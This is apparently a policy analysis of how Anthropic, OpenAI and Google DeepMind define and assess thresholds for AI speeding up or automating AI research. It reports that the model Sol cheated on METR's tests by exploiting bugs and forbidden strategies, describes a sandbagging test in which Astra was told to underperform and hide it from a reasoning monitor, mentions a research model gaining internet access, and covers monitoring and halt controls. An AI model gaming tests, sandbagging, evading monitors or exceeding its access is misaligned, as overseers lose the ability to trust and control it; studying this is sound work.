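Outside review is the most important duty when so much has been redacted. But the rule on heavily redacted risk reports covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that have reached the threshold. Anthropic found that its overall rate of progress had reached the threshold, but it had just reported in the Mythos 5.2 system card that this model had not. The more natural reading of the policy requires a review now, because a doubling is a fact about the company and not about one model, though a narrow reading might not require one until Anthropic names a model that meets the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of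 the finding and would publish further reports.

The formal finding that AI was on course to double Anthropic's pace did not oblige the company to pause, slow its research or withdraw a model. Its strongest commitment, to delay development, applies only while it has a clear lead over its competitors. Its policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

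Defenders of this arrangement can point to the argument about less careful rivals that Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause, and to the access it gave METR, which even Mowshowitz praised. But the threshold was supposed to give people time to prepare, and Mowshowitz had judged in August that the company was not close to completing the safeguards it planned to have ready by then. A finding made three months later left little time to catch up.

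Critics have mostly asked for more disclosure. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Lorica thinks the central finding is significant despite its limits and makes the question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement more urgent for regulators.

In September, Anthropic had already proposed a voluntary remedy in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. These evaluators could notice a further acceleration sooner than a visiting team, but the public's ability to check their conclusions would still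 depend on what Anthropic allowed them to publish.

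## OpenAI's thresholds: a research assistant for everyone, and a fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's lower threshold depends on how much a model helps researchers, so AI could reach it long before replacing anyone. The upper threshold requires a superhuman AI scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's test requires a doubling. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it judged that the model, the most capable it had widely deployed, had not reached even the lower threshold.

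### The wording

Both thresholds come from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025 and was still in use in September 2026. OpenAI had previously covered AI research under a broader heading, model autonomy. It created a separate category, "AI Self-improvement", because it feared a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable human assistant for each of them would, one with the skills of a mid-career research engineer. OpenAI measures the benefit against how the same researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough:

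- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a model "causing a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". It has to do so "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

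The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, compares a model's test results with "indicative thresholds" that the company sets in advance. It then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and senior management takes the final decision.

Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The newer framework covers self-improvement as a loss-of-control risk, and its tiers compare models with human experts and consider whether they can evade monitoring. None of the tiers refers to the pace of research, so the framework has no test for whether AI is speeding up research.

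### What partial automation would do to each level

OpenAI's High threshold is better suited to detecting piecemeal automation than any threshold Anthropic has used. An assistant adds roughly one worker per researcher, so High corresponds to about twice the research labour. In the imaginary laboratory, where AI works ten times as fast as people, labour doubles when AI has automated about 56% of the work. At that point, overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast as before, and almost everyone still has a job.

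By this reading, some laboratories may already have passed the equivalent of High. Kwa estimated that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive in the second quarter of 2026, a larger gain than would be expected from a human assistant. If OpenAI's researchers gained as much, OpenAI could have declared High by the summer. His critics' assumptions imply a factor of about 1.6, which would be too low to declare High. Fixing the baseline at 2024 keeps it from drifting, although researchers who joined later have no 2024 baseline of their own.

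OpenAI's Critical threshold describes an end state. OpenAI calls its first indicator, a superhuman research scientist, "leading", but testing for one has the same weakness as Anthropic's whole-job tests, because research could accelerate a great deal before any single system passed.

The lagging indicator tests for acceleration, so in principle it can detect partial automation, but a fivefold speed-up requires AI to do nearly all the work. On Greenblatt's figures, doubling overall progress takes 5.3 times the old labour, and a fivefold pace takes about 34 times. People could then keep only about 3% of their old work, even if AI did its tasks instantly. If computing power for experiments grew in step with labour, a sevenfold rise in both would be enough, and people could keep about 14%. The imaginary laboratory never reaches the threshold, because full automation makes its progress only 2.1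 times as fast.

The requirement that the speed-up last "several months" adds a delay. Suppose progress jumps to five times the 2024 pace on 1 January, and OpenAI takes "several" to mean six. By the end of June, when the company can first conclude that the threshold has been met, it will have made as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 pace would have produced. That is six or seven steps as large as the one from o1 to o3, each taking four weeks. If "several" means three, it will have made 15 months' worth.

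A gradual acceleration would make the total much larger. If the pace rose steadily over two years to five times the 2024 level, OpenAI would make six years' worth of progress during those two years, and eight and a half by the end of the six-month wait.

OpenAI can choose to act sooner. Its framework calls for work on safeguards to begin once a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and for extra protection during development if the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical. But OpenAI does not specify how far ahead to forecast or what evidence a forecast needs, so early action depends on the same kind of discretion that Anthropic used in November.

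### How OpenAI judged its models

The first models that OpenAI assessed under version 2, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High in any category. OpenAI has judged every model discussed here to be below High on self-improvement, though the evidence has changed considerably.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, lists four evaluations:

- Monorepo-Bench, in which the model reproduces real changes to a large internal codebase. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than earlier models.
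- MLE-Bench, a set of 30 public machine learning competitions. GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor.
- A research debugging test made up of 41 real bugs that had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4.
- OpenAI-Proof Q&A, made up of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The best score was 5.8%, by an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

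OpenAI concluded that it could rule out High, which it now described as being "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer". The framework defines High by how much the model adds to the work of every researcher, so that threshold could detect partial automation. The system card's wording is close to a substitution test, because it compares the model with an engineer. A model that writes code many times faster than a person but cannot find the hardest bugs might not match the engineer, yet still help more than a human assistant would.

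OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed in July and covers three models, the strongest of which is Sol. OpenAI kept the debugging test but replaced most of the others. Monorepo-Bench was nearly saturated, and some of the OpenAI-Proof problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. April's very low OpenAI-Proof scores were therefore weaker evidence against High than they had seemed.

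The new tests cover more of the research process. In one, the model writes and speeds up low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. In another, NanoGPT, it must make a small language model train faster on a single chip; the best human solution cuts the training time by 72%. In a third, the model has five hours to improve an existing open-source model by any legitimate method. A revised MLE-Bench contains 72 competition problems. Sol was strong on the hardware code and much better than GPT-5.5 at NanoGPT. It also improved on the five-hour task, but often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI found that none of the three models reached High, and came to the same conclusion in August about updated versions of Sol and Luna.

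OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) included the same five tests. Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI reported that this was still below its indicative threshold for High but did not state the threshold in the text. It mentioned no such threshold for the other four tests.

| Model | Research debugging | High in self-improvement? | Outside check of this category |
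|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 50.5% | No | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Clearly above GPT-5.5 | No | METR, on full automation |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 78.05% | No | None reported |

Debugging is a sensible skill to watch because bugs waste computing power and delay experiments, and OpenAI expects progress in debugging to be an early sign of progress in research generally. The score rose by 27.5 points in under five months, and another gain of that size would reach the test's maximum score. But even perfect debugging scores would not show whether a model meets the High threshold, because none of the listed evaluations measures how much OpenAI's researchers accomplish with a model compared with 2024. To find out, the company would have to study its own staff, as Anthropic did with surveys and code statistics, though both had faults.

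In its outside check in July, METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that Sol could complete, but the model cheated so often, by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies, that METR did not consider the result robust. METR relied instead on other results and on incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment is evidence about the Critical threshold, but it doesn't settle whether Sol helps as much as giving every researcher an assistant, which a model could easily do without fully automating research.

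Low scores are evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model is trying. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. On Monorepo-Bench, one of the tests OpenAI had used to assess self-improvement in April, the monitor caught no cases of this. When OpenAI told Astra only that it was being watched, without asking it to evade detection, the model did not conceal anything. So there is no sign that Astra held back on the research tests, but OpenAI admits that it probably could not have reliably caught the model if it had.

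According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It has done this in biology, but for self-improvement it evidently considered Astra's score low enough to rule out a crossing.

Declaring High would have required little more of OpenAI, because the only specific safeguard it calls for is a security standard that the company's models already had to meet for their biological and cyber capabilities. This makes it less likely that OpenAI avoided the finding to escape extra requirements. But High is also OpenAI's deadline for significant progress on the safeguards that Critical will need, and a late finding postpones that deadline.

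### A critique of the red line

In May 2026 a LessWrong post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticized the Critical level on several grounds. OpenAI did not reply in the comments shown, but most of the post's claims can be tested against the framework's text and later events.

The post's main criticism is that the threshold triggers too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure is rounded up from two and a half years, based on six months at five times the 2024 pace. The calculation also assumes that progress jumps straight to the fivefold pace and accelerates no further, and relaxing either assumption makes the delay worse. The criticism of the lagging indicator is therefore sound, but the post omits both the provisions for acting on forecasts and the High level, which OpenAI designed as the earlier warning.

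OpenAI's Critical threshold also differs from Anthropic's twofold threshold in its consequences. Reaching Critical obliges OpenAI to halt development, whereas Anthropic's finding in November did not oblige it to stop anything. A company might reasonably set a higher threshold for a more drastic measure, provided that a lower one, in OpenAI's case High, is triggered early enough for the company to prepare.

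The post was right that nobody outside OpenAI had checked GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the US government's AI testing centre had examined the model's biological abilities, and three organisations had examined its cyber abilities. METR's work on GPT-5.6 partly answered the objection, but OpenAI again reported no outside check of self-improvement for Astra. The framework permits this, because OpenAI seeks independent testing only if it thinks a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible".

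The post also calls the lagging indicator unmeasurable, because OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how many months are "several". OpenAI's text supports this criticism, since its only guidance is the example of o1 and o3. The 2024 baseline is also ambiguous because, by nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in the middle or later part of that year, when it introduced reasoning models. The step from o1 to o3 came in the faster period, so five times that pace would be about ten times the pace of early 2024.

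The post also claims that a fivefold acceleration might be within the margin of error, which overstates the uncertainty. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic progress doubles efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval). If the old and new rates were each that uncertain, and the errors were independent, a measured fivefold speed-up could mean a true speed-up of anywhere from about 2.2 to 11 times. An analyst could be confident that progress had accelerated, but not that it had reached five times the old rate.

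The post also describes a "marginal risk" clause as an escape hatch. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer has a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this is the case, publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions limit the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. It is unclear whether the clause could also lift a halt, since it refers only to the level of safeguards.

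As a remedy, the post proposes that development stop when METR's time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. This limit suits gradual automation better than a threshold based on a superhuman scientist, because the time horizon rises with each improvement and anyone can see how much margin is left. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If that doubles every 3.5 months, as the post assumes, and two months means about 330 working hours, models would reach the limit around the middle of 2027. But within two months of the proposal, Sol's cheating prevented METR from getting a robust figure, so a mandatory halt would need a fallback for models that cannot be measured.

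### Pretraining as a test of the lagging indicator

OpenAI has since published pretraining figures that, at first sight, look like the speed-up its lagging indicator describes. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next, and its logarithm is the "loss" that pretraining reduces. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards, and he accepted that competitors would see from the figures where OpenAI stood.

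The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the new pace held for the nine months to November, log-perplexity fell as much in that time as it would have in more than five years at the old pace.

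A sevenfold acceleration lasting nine months exceeds both numbers in the lagging indicator. The sevenfold figure could be an underestimate, since standard scaling laws predict that each reduction in loss takes more effective compute than the last. If OpenAI had defined a generational improvement by pretraining loss, it would now have strong reason to declare Critical, or at least to explain why AI had not caused the acceleration.

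The argument is weakest on what caused the speed-up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw offers an explanation that does not require automation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used computing power accumulated in the meantime for several larger training runs in quick succession. gw does not claim certainty, but considers this the default explanation that others have to beat.

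A backlog could make the speed-up look larger than it is. If the fall in loss since February is spread over the two stalled years as well, the average pace is roughly 2.7 times the old one, well short of fivefold. The stall would also have made the old rate look slow. In the extreme case where pretraining hardly improved in 2024, almost any recovery would count as a fivefold acceleration over that year. If a backlog is the explanation, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up its old ideas and spare chips, so the models of 2027 should help settle the question.

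Pretraining also accounts for only part of progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so pretraining loss could largely miss the framework's own example of a generational improvement.

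Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress this leaves out. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did at the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same split held at OpenAI and progress outside pretraining did not accelerate, a sevenfold pace in pretraining would make overall progress about 3.9 times as fast (range 2.5 to 5.0). Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to closed models, and the calculation assumes that capabilities rise in proportion to the fall in loss. Still, it shows how progress in pretraining could speed up well over fivefold while overall progress stayed below that threshold.

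The record is better evidence that something changed in early 2026 than that AI caused the change. It would support a finding of Critical only alongside evidence that finished models showed a similar acceleration and that AI contributed to both. But it gives OpenAI a reason to use the forecasting provisions in its framework. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

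Perplexity may be more useful for limiting how capable models become. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's proposal is that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Applying such a limit requires neither a 2024 baseline nor a judgement about whether people or AI made the progress, so piecemeal automation could not evade it for lack of either. But developers could still improve their models in other ways, and Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right measure but prefers it to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration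 comes from using that power more efficiently.

### Safeguards that arrived by another route

OpenAI tightened its control over internal models in 2026 without declaring that either self-improvement threshold had been met. It acted after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in its research environments, and after early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and other internal systems.

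OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

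*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes further changes. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

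These measures apply however much of the research AI is doing, and they address the danger that flawed models will corrupt their successors, but not the danger that progress will outpace society's defences. They also depended partly on luck, because the model that prompted them was good at hacking as well as research. An equally useful research model with weaker cyber skills would not have reached the Critical level that led OpenAI to impose its strictest controls.

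The review before staff use is the most relevant to piecemeal automation, because a model begins to speed up research when staff start using it. Reviewers could detect a growing contribution from AI early if they consider how much work researchers hand over to the model as well as how many bugs it can fix.

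## Google DeepMind's thresholds: observed acceleration and whole teams replaced

Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that speeds up research and another for AI that replaces researchers. Its acceleration threshold doesn't specify how much acceleration counts or a baseline year, so Google has more discretion than Anthropic, whose threshold is a doubling, or OpenAI, whose threshold is a fivefold speed-up. In October 2026 Google reported that AI had not significantly accelerated its research. The next month, the head of Google DeepMind called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

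### The wording

Both thresholds are in version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from 17 April 2026 and appears to be still the latest. Google calls them critical capability levels:

- A model reaches *ML R&D acceleration level 1* if it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- A model reaches *ML R&D automation level 1* if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

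Once a model reaches either level, Google has to write a safety case before it releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work, such as automating machine learning research. It can keep developing the model in the meantime. Google recommends security level 3, on a scale from the research organisation RAND, for a model at the acceleration level and level 4 for one at the automation level. It can also decide that its existing security is adequate, for example if similar models elsewhere are no better protected.

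The April revision added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. The only tracked level in this part of the framework concerns stealth, meaning whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Google therefore has no equivalent of OpenAI's High, a lower level for AI that greatly helps researchers without replacing them.

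### How much faster is "substantially" faster

Like other acceleration tests, Google's counts a speed-up regardless of which tasks produced it. How early it would trigger depends on what "substantially" means. In the imaginary laboratory, progress is 25% faster than normal once AI has automated about 62% of the work, 50% faster at 83%, and twice as fast at 99%. Google could reasonably call any of these speed-ups substantial, so it could make the finding while people still did more than a third of their old work or wait until they did almost none.

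When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the previous version of the framework, it wrote that it had sharpened the definitions of its critical levels. The current definition of this level still contains no figure. One advantage of the vague wording is that Google could act on an acceleration that was obvious to its staff even if no single index recorded it. But Google could also use that wording to explain away a 60% speed-up.

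It matters at least as much that Google doesn't specify which years the historical rate covers, so its wording permits either a fixed or a moving baseline. Suppose AI raises a laboratory's pace by 20% every year, and the threshold is 1.5 times the historical rate. If "historical" means a fixed period before AI made a difference, the laboratory passes the threshold during the third year. If it means the average of the previous three years, the ratio of the current pace to that average levels off at about 1.42. The laboratory then never passes the threshold, even though after ten years it is working six times as fast as at the start.

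Google also does not specify whose progress has to accelerate. If it means progress across the whole field, a laboratory that doubled its own pace might speed up the field only slightly, and a rival's AI could do so without any help from Google's models. Google probably means progress inside the company, because it cites its own record of acceleration as evidence.

### Early warning of something in the past

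Google's acceleration level refers to what a model "has been used" to do, so a model can reach it only after somebody has used it and progress has sped up. Anthropic's test, by contrast, covers a doubling the company expects, and OpenAI's framework provides for acting on forecasts.

This fits awkwardly with the timing of Google's assessments, because Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. Suppose it finishes a model in January, gives it to its researchers in February and releases it in March. The researchers use it to build a successor, which they finish in September. In March, they have had the model for a month, and no later model exists to show its effect. In September, Google assesses the successor, which nobody has used yet. If the successor's scores show an acceleration, the older model is the one that met the definition, and the public has had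 it for six months.

Google can reassess the older model, since its risk management continues after release. But the scheduled reassessments are for new versions with greater capabilities, and the older model has not changed.

Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, and these are supposed to give advance warning. They work best when it's possible to measure how far a model is from the critical level. If an attack takes ten steps, a model that can do eight is close to one that can do all ten. The acceleration level has no such scale, because it depends on what happens after people start using the model.

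Google could set the alert at a smaller acceleration. If the level is 1.5 times the old pace and the alert is at 1.25 times, a laboratory whose pace rises by 20% a year would take exactly one year to go from the alert to the level. Measuring the pace would take up much of that year, because a line fitted to a year of scores gives a pace that is about six months out of date.

Alternatively, Google could base the alert on tests of research skill, or on how much work its staff hand over to AI. Both can change before progress speeds up, so they could give early warning. But it is hard to decide which score, or which share of the work, precedes a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's automated tests did not help it answer a similar question, because Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them but could not replace a junior researcher.

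Once a model crosses an alert threshold, Google judges how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. If Google considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test has become too easy. But if AI research is automated piece by piece, Google could change the threshold for one model after another, each slightly better than the last and each still "distant" from a level that Google has not quantified.

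### When AI can replace "any team"

The automation level is a substitution test, so like other whole-job tests, it isn't met until AI can do every essential task. Because it depends on what a model can do, Google could at least test for it before anyone uses the model.

The word "any" most naturally means that AI could replace whichever team one chose, which would make the level almost as demanding as Anthropic's test of its entire research staff. But it could also mean that replacing a single team is enough. If Google had 20 such teams and AI became able to replace one more each month, AI would reach the level after 20 months on the stricter reading and after one month on the looser one. Google recommends very strong security at this level because it fears that someone with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities. That supports the stricter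 reading, since such rapid progress seems unlikely if the model can replace only the team with the most routine work.

Reorganising Google's teams could also change whether AI meets the threshold. Suppose AI takes over half the work of each of ten teams, and Google moves the remaining people into five teams. Those five teams now do only what AI cannot, so AI can replace none of them. If Google had instead put the automated work into a few separate teams, the same AI could have replaced those teams completely. Defining the teams as they were on a fixed date would avoid this problem.

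Google's condition on cost is also stricter than Anthropic's factor of five, so it could delay the finding for longer.

### Google's own record as evidence

For most dangers, Google relies on conservative tests because outsiders may try harder than its own testers to get a harmful result out of a model. But it does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does. Google therefore reasons that if its own staff cannot speed up their work much with a model, that is good evidence about what the model can do. It may use its record of how much models have sped up its research, alongside the usual tests, to judge whether a model is near either level.

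This is a sensible use of evidence, especially for detecting piecemeal automation, because real work includes much that benchmarks leave out. Anthropic tried to collect the same kind of evidence with its staff survey and code statistics.

But even a capable model may have a record of little acceleration if researchers are slow to change how they work or don't have enough chips to test the extra ideas it gives them. A rival that adopted AI faster could get more out of an equally capable model. A new model also has hardly any record when Google assesses it for release, so the evidence would mostly concern its predecessors.

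The record is also available only to Google. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April revision, considers the new version an improvement overall but finds its governance section thin, and criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This criticism applies especially to the acceleration level, because outsiders can run their own tests of a public model but cannot observe how it changed work at Google.

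### Systems of models, assessed one model at a time

Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", and gives this as a reason not to recommend even stronger security. A thief who stole one model would lack the other models, the software that connects them and the working habits of Google's researchers, so the theft would do less harm.

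This is a realistic description of piecemeal automation, but it makes the acceleration level harder to apply, because the level describes what *a model* has been used to do. Suppose Google makes five changes in a year: it introduces a stronger model for planning experiments, introduces a cheap one for writing routine code, improves the software through which they work together, lets them run experiments overnight, and stops requiring a person to approve minor changes. If each change makes progress 8% faster, the total speed-up is about 47%. An assessor who examined the two new models separately would find an 8% gain from each, and the other three changes would produce no new model to assess.

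Google's process partly allows for this. Its testers try to give a model suitable tools and enough computing power to show what systems built on it could do, and the general definition of a critical level covers "models or systems". Google could therefore decide that the whole arrangement had met the acceleration level, but its process doesn't specify when to consider that question. To decide whether an updated model needs a new full assessment, Google looks at features such as its size, its origin and its scores on general benchmarks. None of these changes when staff give an existing model more freedom.

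Google could solve most of the problem by reviewing its research as a whole, say every three months. It could then ask how much faster it was working than in a fixed past period and which uses of AI had contributed, without dividing the credit among models. It would still have to decide which models needed the stronger security, and that might be all the models in the system.

### What Google found

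Google concluded in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a critical level in any area, including machine learning research, although some of its capabilities had risen significantly. That November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed machine learning research among four areas of possible severe risk, and treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory area. The April revision combined machine learning research and misalignment.

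Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses Argon against the critical levels and also contains a "holistic assessment" of the risks from AI research beyond the individual model. The main findings of the holistic assessment were that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI was automating some components of the work but humans remained involved.

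Neither level detects piecemeal automation at the stage these findings describe. If Google reports no significant acceleration, it cannot consistently find that progress is accelerating substantially. A model also cannot have fully automated every team while people are still involved in the work.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI already wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reports that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

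The 88% figure is good evidence that AI has not fully automated the work. It is much weaker evidence about acceleration, because the same category could include a change that a person wrote over two days and one that AI wrote after a person typed one sentence. The figure could stay the same even if researchers became several times as fast at coding.

The steady index is more relevant, but it can easily miss a moderate acceleration. METR's interval for Anthropic ran from about a fifth below its central estimate to almost half above it. If Google's index is equally noisy, the true pace could be almost 1.5 times the old one even though the measured pace has not changed. The imaginary laboratory reaches that pace when AI has automated about 82% of the work. The evidence makes a doubling of the pace at Google unlikely, but it does not show that AI has had little effect.

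An outside check like METR's at Anthropic could have made the finding more convincing. Google's report has sections on independent testing for biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but none in its assessment of the research levels or its holistic assessment of research risks.

### Whether Kavukcuoglu contradicted the finding

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, gave a different impression in an interview with the *Financial Times* on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that he also credited it with more frequent releases. Google had released four Gemini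 4 models since October: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the term "recursive self-improvement", which can mean AI that develops its successors without people but here also covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug them. In an August article on Google DeepMind's strategy chief, TNW similarly distinguished between models that already help improve AI in narrow ways and fully autonomous self-improvement, which does not yet exist. Kavukcuoglu said on the laboratory's podcast on 19 November that it was still far from a complete cycle without human intervention, which agrees with Google's finding that humans remained involved.

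AI can also be a major factor in progress without making progress faster than before, if it only offsets the growing difficulty of research. Anthropic excluded this case from its threshold in July, and Google's level also excludes it, because the level compares progress with historical rates. In this case, Google's index would keep rising in a straight line, and Kavukcuoglu could be right that AI is a major factor even if the October report is also right that there has been no significant acceleration.

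More frequent releases also do not prove that research has sped up. A laboratory can release several versions of similar ability, or split a year's progress across more releases.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on Argon. In October, Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to computing power and organisational investment. In November, Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement much of the credit for recent gains, apparently including those of the Gemini 4 family, to which Argon belongs. Both could be right if AI helped Google use its additional computing power well. Kavukcuoglu said on the podcast that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next generations of Gemini and used it to run experiments. A gain from such experiments could be credited to chips or to AI, so dividing the credit is partly a matter of judgement, as it is with Anthropic's speed-up.

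The two statements also had different purposes. Google had a reason to be cautious about making a formal finding of acceleration, because it would have required a safety case and brought a recommendation of stronger security. Kavukcuoglu had a reason to emphasise self-improvement, because Google was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, and TNW had reported in August that rivals were questioning whether Google DeepMind knew enough about it to keep up.

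So the statements do not strictly contradict each other, but they leave outsiders unsure how much AI contributes. Radar Digital notes that Google did not disclose what share of computing power the agents control or what share of recent gains came from automating research. The situation may also have changed after October. Handing experiments to agents is the kind of workflow change that Google expects to cause acceleration, and its framework does not require a new assessment when agents it has already assessed receive more computing power.

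## Measuring the share of research tasks that AI performs

Google's 88% figure for human involvement covers only changes to code. In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Such a figure can rise while every researcher still has a job and before progress has doubled, so it could give an early warning of piecemeal automation, depending on how Anthropic calculates it.

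### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

To list what its researchers do, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 task types, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

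The judge used a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI had proposed in June along with its own list of research tasks.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, occasional help, or real assistance while a person does most of the task | Under 10% |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | At least 64% |
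| 4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | 0% |

Claude can lead a task without choosing the problem or working unsupervised. For example, it leads when an engineer asks it to find out why a training run has slowed down, reads its diagnosis and approves its fix. The zero at level 5 fits what METR found inside the company in the autumn. According to a summary by Globaia, AI still could not make major advances in the core parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

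### Which tasks count, and for how much

A company that combines hundreds of ratings into one percentage has to decide how much each kind of task counts, and every choice has a drawback. If Anthropic's 378 most detailed task types counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. All 98 could be routine, while deciding which findings to use in the next large training run would count for only about 0.3%.

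Weighting tasks by the time people spend on them avoids this problem, but it undercounts tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose debugging takes half of researchers' time until AI takes the lead on it and cuts that time to a tenth. Debugging would then fill only 9% of their week, so the measure would show AI leading 9% of the work, even though debugging used to take half their time.

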